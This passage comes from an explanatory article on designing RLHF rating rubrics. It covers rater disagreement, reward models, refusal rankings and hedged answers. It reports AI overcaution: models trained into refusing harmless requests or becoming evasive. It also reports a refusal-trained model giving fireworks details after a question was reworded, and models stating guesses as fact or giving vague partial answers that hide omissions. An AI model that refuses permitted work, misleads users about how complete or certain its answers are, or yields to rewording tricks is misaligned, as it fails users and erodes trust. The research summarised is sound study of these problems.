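| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
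| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160 per cent, or an average of 1.6 causes per pair. Verbosity is the most common cause in both collections. In one pair, raters split over a 356-word and a 53-word answer about which necklace to give as a gift. Individual raters want different amounts of detail, whatever their average preference for length.

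Most of the refusal disputes in MultiPref were about how to decline, not whether to. For example, one prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and rejected the premise. A rubric that only covers choosing between a refusal and an answer would not settle pairs like this. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due more to its prompts than to its raters, since MultiPref includes prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies.

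These percentages are shares of the disputed pairs. Disputes over complying versus refusing make up about 2 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref (5 per cent of the 39 per cent that are disputed) and 1 per cent in HelpSteer2. A pilot with 300 randomly chosen pairs from MultiPref would contain about six of them, too few to write a rule from, so the rubric writer should add borderline requests to the pilot.

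Hedged answers need the same treatment, because the taxonomy has no category for hedging. If raters disagree over whether to prefer an unsure answer or a confident wrong one, their disagreement might be listed under errors, under the model's capabilities, or nowhere. The table therefore doesn't show how often hedging divides raters, and the lack of a category isn't evidence that they agree about it.

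The figures are also rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each collection, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement. It was only moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. If a share of 5 per cent comes from 100 pairs, it represents five pairs, and the true share could easily be between 2 and 11 per cent.

A more serious limit is that the researchers collected no new labels, so they inferred each cause of disagreement from the responses without asking the raters for their reasons. When one response is seven times as long as the other, a coder can plausibly name verbosity as the cause even if the rater chose almost at random. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and the modest shares they attribute to errors support this. But their taxonomy has no category for a rater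 like Paul, who has no settled preference.

### How reward models and graders treat a divided pair

If raters are evenly divided, a reward model should give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard reward models do this. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority label for each pair, and examined pairs the models had not seen.

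On MultiPref, the reward model was more confident on pairs where raters disagreed than on pairs where they agreed. It gave its favoured response an average predicted probability of 0.786 when no rater opposed the majority's choice, 0.798 on diverging pairs, and 0.820 when raters had significant preferences in both directions. The last figure corresponds to a score gap of about 1.5. Some confidence on diverging pairs is reasonable, since they include three-to-one splits, but the model should have been less confident on them than on pairs where raters agreed. On HelpSteer2 it was slightly less confident on diverging pairs, at 0.722 against 0.751.

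Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's barely helped. On MultiPref, the reward model's average confidence fell to 0.669 for pairs where raters agreed and 0.663 for pairs where they diverged, so it became less confident on both but still barely distinguished them. If a rubric leaves a disagreement unresolved, the reward model may therefore favor one side as strongly as if every rater had agreed.

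The researchers also built reward models that predict both an average score and a spread for each response. A wide spread marks a response that some people would like and others would not. On MultiPref, their model predicted preferences as accurately as the standard one (66 per cent). When given a random diverging pair and a random agreed pair, it ranked the diverging pair as more disputed about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the standard model and 50 per cent for chance. The model could help a rubric writer choose candidates for a second pilot, but it misses too many disagreements to replace the raters.

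A model grader is no better as a substitute. Zhang and colleagues tested one that picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1 per cent of those where they agreed. When raters disagreed about whether to comply, it picked the complying response 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. Between two refusals, it usually picked one that suggested professional help over one that didn't, and it marked down refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply. A developer who relied only on this grader would find few disputes and would settle them by its preferences.

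### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, consider whether some raters have no stable preference to record. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. In many surveys, people produce an opinion because someone asked for one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing a clearly good response with a clearly bad one is easier, and expect more trouble with judgements about values.

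The researchers looked for contradictions in two datasets in which the same person had judged very similar material more than once. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 raters score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, and found that 20 per cent of the matched judgements in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Some of the matches differed in wording and even in meaning, so not every gap is a contradiction.

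PRISM also contained 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to the same reply from the same model. One person scored a greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the rater having no preference. In 14 more, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. In one of these, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Four cases looked like inattention, and one like a real but unformed view.

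These categories depend partly on what the researchers thought people could care about. They classed every inconsistency over a greeting as having no preference behind it because they couldn't think of one that would explain it. The 44 cases also include only contradictions, so they don't show how often raters in general lack an opinion.

PluriHarms shows the effect of wording more clearly. On three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 17 per cent of raters' judgements differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. A pilot can include a few reworded prompts to check for this effect.

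A developer should be careful about dropping the inconsistent raters, because doing so can change which prompts are judged harmful. In PluriHarms, filtering them out changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. The abstract presents this gap between the halves as the effect of filtering, but dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

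Part of the link between strictness and consistency may come from the scale. A rater who gives nearly every prompt more than 90 has little room to contradict herself, so strict raters can look more consistent than they are. Filtering out inconsistent raters can therefore make the labels stricter about harm without anyone having decided that they should be. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and they found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well enough for a developer to screen raters in advance. A cautious developer would drop a rater's wavering labels on particular pairs, as with Paul, and compare the verdicts before and after removing any rater entirely.

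### Rule, majority or different answers for different users

Once errors and wavering have been ruled out, the developer can settle the remaining disputes by rule, let the majority of raters settle them, or have the model respond differently to different users. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the choice depends on the raters' role, which developers rarely spell out. He distinguishes three roles: applying the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to review, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of the public.

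| Role of raters | Whom to choose | A question that fits | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which response best fits company policy? | As noise, to correct against the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this claim true? | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about public attitudes | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | As information, by keeping the share on each side |
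| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to write this? | By a procedure that people can accept as fair, often a vote |

High agreement is a sensible goal when raters extend the developer's judgement or report facts. When they represent the public, low agreement may mean that the public is divided, so a kappa of 0.268 is not in itself a failure. If the developer removes raters who disagree with company staff, the sample no longer represents the public. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat.

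Coyne also describes fragmentation, which happens when the instructions don't tell raters which role they have. When raters are asked to choose outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may guess the company's policy, another may consult her own values, and a third may think of what most people would accept. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement is often low. He offers no experimental evidence, but a pilot could test the idea by giving two groups of raters the same pairs with different versions of the question.

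A majority vote works best for questions of fact. If each of three raters independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a claim, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. Matters of taste have no right answer, so a vote just overrides the minority, and training can then amplify the majority's lead.

Tailoring answers to each user is attractive when the choice affects only that user. A model can write briefly for one user and at length for another if it has some sign of what each wants. But users' preferences must be stable enough to learn, and the evidence on contradictory raters casts doubt on that for some people and topics. Tailoring is also a poor way to settle refusals, because someone who wants to track a former partner would choose the less cautious answer, and the former partner would have no say.

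Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing a role for raters in each. He would leave style mostly to the developer, informed by evidence about what customers like, and factual accuracy to people who know the subject. He would have a representative body with real authority decide whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy or decline to answer, even when the question has a factual answer, such as who won the 2020 US election.

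Under that division, no single party settles every dispute over refusals, hedging and length. Length is largely a matter of style, so the developer can set a rule and use the pilot to learn what users find useful. Knowledgeable raters can establish whether the claim in a hedged answer is right, but how sure the model should sound at given odds is a policy choice. Experts can estimate how much answering a borderline request would help an attacker, but the acceptable level of risk is a question of values. Coyne acknowledges that separate decisions leave the problem of how to weigh them when they conflict.

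### Does a detailed rubric only return the developer's opinion?

One objection to settling disputes by rule is that the developer then learns nothing new from the labels. If the rubric requires raters to prefer the shorter answer and they comply, their agreement shows that they can follow instructions, not that anyone likes shorter answers. InstructGPT's developers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they favoured raters whose labels agreed with their own. Coyne takes seriously the charge that this is elitist and paternalistic, since a few employees would decide how a model responds to everyone who uses it.

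A developer still influences preference data when the rubric is vague, because it chooses the prompts, recruits the raters and combines the labels. A vague rubric also lets the raters' unexamined habits affect those labels. Outsiders can criticise a written rule if the developer publishes it, but a bias in the labels may go unnoticed until it appears in the model.

Coyne gives two further arguments for letting developers decide. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, especially in matters of style, and a company that decides for itself remains clearly responsible for the result. He warns against claiming that raters or the public made a decision the company controlled, because that would shift the blame to them while the company kept the power to decide.

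Raters can still use their own judgment under a detailed rubric. A developer can write a rule that refers to a standard outside its own opinions, such as "prefer the answer that gives this user what they need to act". Raters then supply knowledge the developer lacks, such as whether a beginner could follow the baking advice. Coyne allows for this mixture of roles, provided the developer chooses raters for their ability to judge by that standard and not for agreeing with the staff.

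The reply is strongest for length, where a bad rule wastes some of users' time and the developer can easily reverse it. It is weaker for refusals on contested political subjects, where the developer's interest in its product doesn't obviously entitle it to decide what the public can discuss with a model. For those refusals, consulting a representative sample would answer the objection only if the developer agreed in advance to follow the result.

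## When a refusal should beat an answer

A rater can choose between a refusal and an answer by judging the request or the response. In the first approach, the rater prefers a refusal if the user seems to intend harm. In the second, the rater considers what anyone could do with the text. Both approaches favour a refusal when a user wants help with a robbery, but they can disagree about borderline requests because the prompt seldom shows what the user intends.

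### Apparent intent or content

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of what can go wrong when a model learns to judge requests. They twice asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, for the same technical details about setting off a fireworks component. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but gave a bare refusal when the wording sounded a little more suspicious. Anyone it refused could have got the details by rewording the question.

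The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But OpenAI did change its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy depended on whether the user asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A question about car thieves' most effective strategies, for example, may get a broad overview of commonly known methods but nothing more detailed.

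Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse, even if the policy would otherwise allow such general information. Outside jokes and fiction, people rarely claim a harmful purpose they don't have. A stated good purpose is weaker evidence, since a thief can say he is a locksmith. A rubric can therefore require a refusal when the user states a harmful purpose, without permitting forbidden detail because the user states a good one.

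Raters who judge a response by its content don't have to guess the user's motives, but they must be able to recognise dangerous detail, and most raters are not chemists or security engineers.

### What counts as a refusal

Researchers use the same words for different kinds of refusal, so a rubric needs to define any terms it borrows from them. In *SafeSwitch* (2025), a soft refusal gives detailed reasons and constructive suggestions, which makes it a refusal with redirection. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses "soft refusal" for a reply tailored to a sensitive situation, such as one that acknowledges a distressed user's feelings but declines to describe methods of self-harm.

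The meaning of "partial compliance" is even less settled. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a deliberately vague reply that appears cooperative, with no mention of anything being withheld. The instructions for human evaluators in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) would count the same reply as a refusal, because it seems helpful but withholds the core information. A partial answer like the one in the tracker example is different again, because it contains real information that the user can act on.

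It helps to classify a response by what it does and ignore what it says it is doing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, so a response that apologises, says it can't help and then gives the instructions anyway counts as full compliance. The reason for a refusal is recorded separately: none, lack of ability, the developer's policy, or the wrongness of the act. Two of the researchers coded 100 responses this way and agreed on every action and every reason. But they had already refined the categories through three rounds of pilot coding, so raters new to the scheme would probably agree less.

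A model grader matched the human label for 95 per cent of the responses when classifying the action, but only 83 per cent of the time when judging whether a refusal had supplied useful alternative content. "I'd be happy to help with something else" looks like a redirection but offers no useful alternative. A rubric that ranks redirections above bare refusals needs an example of an empty offer like this, or raters and graders may reward the phrase.

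### Matching the response to the request

Mu and colleagues sort requests into classes before anyone compares responses, and specify an ideal type of response for each class. Their policy, simplified for experiments at OpenAI, covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each area includes requests the model should fulfil. For instance, it should classify or summarise hateful material, but not write more of it.

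Rules that cover whole topics don't make this distinction. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's conversations with chatbots, uses a grader to sort refusals into correct and false ones. The grader's prompt defines a refusal as correct if the query was harmful or sensitive, and lists hate speech, self-harm and sexual content as examples. Read literally, this definition makes it correct to refuse to summarise the history of a hate campaign.

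Broad principles leave whoever applies them to decide which requests to refuse. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of the 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. The Spec had six rules on content, such as not providing "information hazards", with only a handful of examples. The paper also notes that the principles used in Constitutional AI relied on adjectives such as "toxic" and "dangerous" without listing what these covered.

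The table below combines the classes from Mu and colleagues with the newer OpenAI policy. Neither source ranks all four kinds of response for every class, so the full ranking is a proposal based on both. The examples are invented.

| Class of request | Example | Order of responses, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, including analysis of harmful material | "Summarise this news report about a burglary" | Full answer, partial answer, refusal with redirection, bare refusal |
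| Borderline, with a permissible part | "How do car thieves operate?" | Partial answer, refusal with redirection, bare refusal, full answer with forbidden detail |
| Nothing permissible | "Write a program that steals passwords" | Refusal with redirection, bare refusal, any part of the answer |
| Stated intent to harm | "I'm going to steal my neighbour's car. How do thieves do it?" | Refusal with redirection, bare refusal, partial answer, full answer |
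| Risk of self-harm | A distressed user asks about methods | Refusal that acknowledges the distress and points to support, bare refusal, any answer about methods |
| Beyond the model's ability | "What does the 9.15 train cost today?", with no access to fares | Refusal that says what is missing and where to find it, bare refusal, invented fare |

A borderline question belongs in the top row if its full answer contains nothing the policy forbids. If a rubric writer puts every question about crime in the second row, the model will learn to withhold harmless facts. The order also applies only if each response is a decent example of its type. A refusal with redirection that accuses a student of planning a crime may be worse than a short "I can't help with that", and a partial answer that omits everything useful should not rank above a redirection to a good source.

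Raters can usually place a request in the table more reliably before reading the responses, since a fluent answer can make a request seem more innocent than it is. The writer can also label each prompt with its class. That removes one source of disagreement, but raters then can't correct a misplaced prompt unless the form has a box for it.

### When the model can't help

Most classifications of refusals cover only requests a model should not fulfil. Von Recum and colleagues add requests it cannot fulfil because it lacks information, a tool or a skill. Declining those requests matters for accuracy, because a model that never declines them will make things up.

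When a model can't do a task, a refusal should beat an invented answer. If a user asks for today's fare and the model has no access to fares, a precise price is worse than no price, because the user might plan around it. The refusal should lose if the model could have done the task. For example, "I can't translate Portuguese" is wrong when the other response in the pair is a good translation.

Raters need to know which tools the model had. "I can't check today's fares" is an honest answer from a model without web access, but a model that could have searched should have done so. Raters also need to see any instructions from the company running the service. A bank's assistant may decline to write a poem because the bank told it to stick to banking, and a rater who sees only the user's message would call that over-refusal.

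Any reason given for a refusal should also be the real one. Mu and colleagues describe the ideal refusal of a criminal request as a short apology and "a statement of inability to comply". This wording is harmless because "I can't help with that" can mean "I won't" in ordinary speech. But "I don't have any information about car theft" would be false and could mislead users about what the model knows. Raters should prefer a refusal that makes clear the model is choosing not to help over one in which it pretends not to know. Cases where the model knows only part of the answer, or is unsure of it, need a separate rule because the choice there is between hedging and guessing.

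### Four ways to rank three answers about car theft

Sorting requests into classes doesn't remove the need to weigh helpfulness against safety, because in some pairs neither response is ideal. Suppose there are three responses to the question about how car thieves operate. The full answer describes methods in enough detail to copy. The overview describes commonly known methods in general terms and says how owners can protect their cars. The third is a bare refusal. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

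| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Four simple rules produce three different rankings.

| Rule | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first, safety only to break ties | Full answer | Overview | Bare refusal |
| Average of the two scores | Overview | Full answer | Bare refusal |
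| Product of the two scores | Overview | Full answer | Bare refusal |
| Safety of at least 0.5, then helpfulness | Overview | Bare refusal | Full answer |

The overview beats the bare refusal under every rule because it is equally safe and more helpful, so raters can label that pair without deciding how to weigh safety against helpfulness. The full answer beats the bare refusal under the first three rules but loses under the last, so two careful raters who agree on every score could still submit opposite labels.

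The overview wins easily only because its safety score is perfect. If raters gave it 0.9, a rubric that put safety strictly first would favour the bare refusal. Anthropic's early harmlessness labels probably made its model evasive in roughly this way.

The average and the product rank these three responses in the same order, whatever the full answer's safety score. The full answer has perfect helpfulness and the other two have perfect safety, so under both rules the full answer beats another response only if its safety score exceeds that response's helpfulness score. It therefore ranks below the refusal only if its safety score is under 0.1, the refusal's helpfulness score.

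Averaging the helpfulness and safety scores can rank responses differently from multiplying them when a response falls short on both counts. Suppose a rambling, evasive reply scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, and a thoroughly dangerous answer scores 1.0 and 0.0. The dangerous answer has the higher average (0.50 to 0.45), but the evasive reply has the higher product (0.14 to 0). High helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero in an average, but not in a product.

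A minimum safety score protects most firmly, but small differences near the minimum have large effects. If the full answer's safety score rose from 0.49 to 0.51, it would move from last place to first, ahead of the overview, and raters can't score that finely. The rule works better when the minimum is a list of specific content that no response may contain. Raters can then check for the listed items and rank the responses that pass by helpfulness. Multiplying the scores suits a reward computed by machine, where the scores can vary smoothly.

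### Detailed rules in place of rater instinct

Whether a bare refusal should rank above or below a refusal with redirection is also open to dispute. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, remark that some raters value strict refusals and others appreciate redirection, but they didn't measure how many held each view.

Mu and colleagues give an example of raters' personal biases. Some raters judging replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. These raters were trying to reward a good redirection, and they would have known what to look for if a rule had required support available where the user lives.

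Their method, Rule Based Rewards, replaces most of the raters' work on safety with a model grader and a detailed policy. The researchers break the policy down into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response apologises, judges the user or provides any of what the user asked for. A grader estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the total reward is

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

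R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a feature of the response, usually the probability that one of the statements is true, and each w is the weight on that feature. The researchers choose the weights so that, when the model should refuse a request, a good refusal scores higher than a judgemental one, and both score higher than an answer with forbidden content. The helpfulness score alone did not separate the three.

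A research team compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. One trained only on helpfulness data, another also used human safety labels, and the third used the rules. Researchers on the team then judged the replies without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
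| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules cut over-refusal to about a fifth of its level under human labels, but they also led to some unsafe replies. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what those replies contained. The test had only 70 requests that the model should have refused, so the safety figures are too imprecise to justify the decimal places reported.

The raters for the cautious human-label model had worked on similar prompts for months and had detailed guidelines for scoring from 1 to 7, so vague instructions don't explain its caution. An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the test, and Mu and colleagues traced this to the choice of responses for raters to score. Raters had many examples of good refusals to harmful requests, but only a third of the harmless requests came with a bad refusal. The reward model was therefore trained on three good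 refusals for every bad one and learned to score all refusals highly. Safety data made up just 1 per cent of its training data. Replacing one of the weaker responses to each harmless request with a refusal fixed the worst of the problem. Even a rubric that ranks responses perfectly will fail in the same way if raters rarely see a refusal that should rank below an answer.

Under the guidelines, a short, plain refusal also earned the full 7 points when the policy required one. Raters took off a point for each flaw, such as judgemental language, and scored any response with forbidden content at 1. Nine months later, OpenAI published a scale on which the same short refusal gets the lowest mark.

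### Safe-completions and the scale behind them

Yuan and colleagues call their approach safe-completion training, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal with redirection. In the next stage, one reward model scores the safety of each response, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is the product of the two:

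r = h × s

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly or offering a relevant alternative. A good redirection can therefore score much higher than the 0.1 that the bare refusal got in the car-theft example, which rewards the model for giving a useful reply when it can't give the one the user wanted.

To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture and amount of safety training. One learned when to refuse and the other learned safe-completions. Model graders then judged their replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on borderline requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Its unsafe replies also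 tended to be less harmful.

Helpfulness rose a little on harmless and borderline requests and by more than a full point out of 4 on malicious ones. The larger gain may overstate the benefit to users, because the scale gives 1 to a response with no value, such as an outright refusal, 2 to safety advice, and 3 to a partial answer or a concrete alternative. A model that replaces "I can't help with that" with advice or alternatives therefore gains a point or two, whether or not anyone benefits. The scores also covered only responses that had passed the safety check, so the two versions' averages may come from somewhat different sets of prompts.

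The human evaluation is better evidence because reviewers did not use this scale. Three to five people compared the two versions' replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30 per cent; the rest were ties. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion replies as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal version's replies. They also favoured safe-completions when they had to choose which reply better balanced helpfulness and safety.

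Reviewers who were free to find a bare refusal just as useful mostly didn't, so the advantage doesn't come only from how the scale is defined. But the question still favored fuller refusals, because someone who has to say which of two refusals is more *helpful* will usually choose the one with more in it. The reviewers also hadn't written the prompts themselves, so they couldn't say whether a suggested alternative had solved anyone's problem. The helpfulness figures combine harmless, borderline and malicious prompts. They support preferring a partial answer or a redirection to a bare refusal in general, but they are much weaker evidence for doing so when a user has just announced a plan to hurt someone.

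Yuan and colleagues compared whole models, whose replies differed in many ways. A cleaner test would hold safety constant and vary only the form of the reply. Reviewers would see a bare refusal, a refusal with one relevant alternative, and a refusal padded with general advice to the same length as the second. If they rated the padded version as highly as the relevant one, their preference would be for length or politeness.

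### What users think of being refused

Zheng and colleagues came closer to such a test. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific and gave them requests with an assigned motive, benign or malicious. Participants then rated one of five types of response: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection, a vague partial answer or a full answer. They liked the full answer best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Among the rest, they disliked the vague partial answer least and the direct refusal most, with explained refusals and redirections in between.

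The study supports ranking a bare refusal last among the safe responses, but it gives less support for partial answers than its conclusion suggests. The partial answers in the study were deliberately vague and did not disclose any omissions. Participants may have liked them because they didn't notice that anything was missing. A rubric that rewards this style would teach a model to mislead people about how complete its answers are, and a user might act on a partial answer believing it was complete. A partial answer with a note such as "I've left out the details of how each method works" is more honest, but the study did not test how people react to one.

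Participants who preferred the full answer were also never choosing something that could injure anyone. The researchers screened every response for harmful content, and one of the sample requests was for classic jokes.

The researchers also had five reward models and a model grader score the five types of response. The partial answer often scored lowest among the refusals, and several models ranked the direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. A developer who used these models to label refusal pairs would push its policy away from the response that users minded least. The low scores might have been justified, though, because the partial answer was so vague.

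People with real requests judge refusals more harshly than the participants did. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt and vote for the better of two models' replies. Many votes had no clear winner, so even ordinary responses won only 36 per cent of the time. Refusals for lack of ability won 16 per cent of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 per cent. Against ordinary responses, ethical refusals won 4 per cent of the time. Users were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

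Some of the gap between 16 and 8 per cent may come from the prompts, because people who ask for live train times differ from people who ask for something illicit. But the overall penalty for refusing is so large that training a model on these votes without adjustment would teach it almost never to refuse. The votes come from the people who wanted the answer and exclude those it might harm.

Refusals also sometimes end the conversation. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses this variation to estimate the effect of a refusal. In seven of the 13 conversation samples with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. It had no clear effect in the other six. The largest drop was for the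 original GPT-4 from March 2023, and most of the models are several generations old.

These losses matter to a business, but a rubric can't treat another message from the user as a sign of a good reply. In one sample, users seemed slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users trying the same request again. A refusal that makes a would-be stalker give up also ends the conversation, but it is a success. The study doesn't distinguish bare refusals from redirections, so it doesn't show which leads to greater losses.

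### The case for firm refusals

Most of this evidence favours helping the user in some way over refusing. But it comes from raters, graders and users who each looked at a single exchange, which doesn't show some of the strongest reasons to refuse.

A rater sees one request, but the rule applies to everyone who sends a similar one. Suppose a share p of those people would misuse the answer. Each honest user gains a benefit b, and each misuse does additional harm H, beyond what the person could have done without the model. On average, answering does more good than harm if

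(1 − p) × b > p × H, which is the same as H/b < (1 − p)/p

To use invented numbers, if one person in a thousand would misuse the answer, the right-hand side is 999. An overview of car theft passes easily, because a thief learns almost nothing from it and H is close to zero. Step-by-step instructions would fail if each misuse did 5,000 times as much harm as an honest use did good, even though 999 out of 1,000 people asking were honest. A rater who pictures a typical user will picture an honest one and favour the answer. Raters can rarely be certain of a user's good faith, but they rarely need to be, because a small enough H makes the answer acceptable for almost any p.

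Raters also may not recognise the dangerous part of an answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that questions that look like general biology can lead to highly dangerous content. Their reviewers judged safety without the policy and, presumably, mostly without training in the relevant science. To such a reviewer, an answer can look like a harmless overview even when it supplies the one fact an attacker was missing. Someone can also combine harmless-looking partial answers from separate conversations, which a rater judging a single response would not catch.

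A partial answer requires the model to stop at the right level of detail, which is harder than declining, and a user can keep pressing for a little more. A short refusal discloses nothing and leaves little room for a lecture. Li and colleagues found that 16 recent models, given 200 harmful prompts, mostly justified their refusals on ethical grounds, and they warn that this can shame or provoke users in sensitive situations. A refusal with no moral comment would avoid that.

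But training a model to refuse does not guarantee that it will. The refusal-trained o3 gave full details about the fireworks component because the question sounded innocent. Yuan and colleagues also tested their matched models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, and the safe-completion version was about as safe as the refusal version and more helpful. However, the graders applied OpenAI's own policy, so neither model's score would have reflected a danger that the policy's writers had overlooked.

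The case for firm rules is strongest where the possible harm is severe and hard for a layperson to spot, as with biological weapons. There, experts should decide in advance which content is forbidden, and the rubric should tell raters to prefer even a bare refusal to any response that contains it. Raters shouldn't be allowed to excuse a violation because the user sounded sincere. They should be able to send pairs they are unsure about to a specialist, because forcing them to choose would turn a layperson's guess about a dangerous subject into training data.

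For car theft and most other borderline requests, the worst outcome is more limited and the useful part of the answer is easier to separate from the rest. A bare refusal to a car theft question withholds information that could help owners protect their cars and that thieves can already find in a newspaper.

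## When a hedged answer should beat a confident one

A model without access to train fares should decline to quote a fare. More often, a model has some idea of the answer but might be wrong. It can state its best guess as fact, add a hedge, or admit that it doesn't know. A rater comparing two of these responses has to weigh how true a claim is against how confident it sounds.

Chatbots have tended to state guesses as facts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, hedged in only 7.5 per cent of its responses and never declined to answer.

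### Four kinds of answer

Sorting answers by truth and by wording gives four kinds, shown here with invented replies about the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | "The canal opened in 1869." | "The canal opened in 1867." |
| Hedged | "I think the canal opened in 1869, but I'm not certain of the year." | "I think the canal opened in 1867, but I'm not certain of the year." |

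People treat a plain statement as a confident one, even when it contains no phrase such as "I'm certain". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people in the United States hard questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of a model's reply. Participants said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain it's". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time. A rubric should therefore count a plain claim as confident.

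These shares help justify a ranking. Suppose a user gains 1 from relying on a correct answer, loses 3 from relying on a wrong one, and gains 0.8 from looking the answer up, which takes some trouble but gives the right answer. (These values are invented.) If nine in ten users rely on an answer when it is confident and one in ten when it is hedged, the averages are as follows.

| Response | Calculation | Average value |
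|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Hedged and correct | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.82 |
| "I don't know" | Everyone looks it up | 0.80 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 0.8 | −2.62 |

The order stays the same for any values, as long as relying on a correct answer is better than looking the answer up, and looking it up is better than relying on a wrong one. "I don't know" falls between the two hedged answers.

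The values do affect how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge. In this example, hedging lowers the value of a right answer by 0.16 and raises the value of a wrong one by 3.04, so the model should hedge unless its answer is at least 95 per cent likely to be right. If looking things up were slow and worth only 0.2, the threshold would fall to 80 per cent. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, the model should always guess. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest that a model built for entertainment could sound certain on weaker grounds than one built for critical work. Raters can agree on the order and still disagree about pairs because they imagine different stakes.

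### Hedges that help the user and hedges that don't

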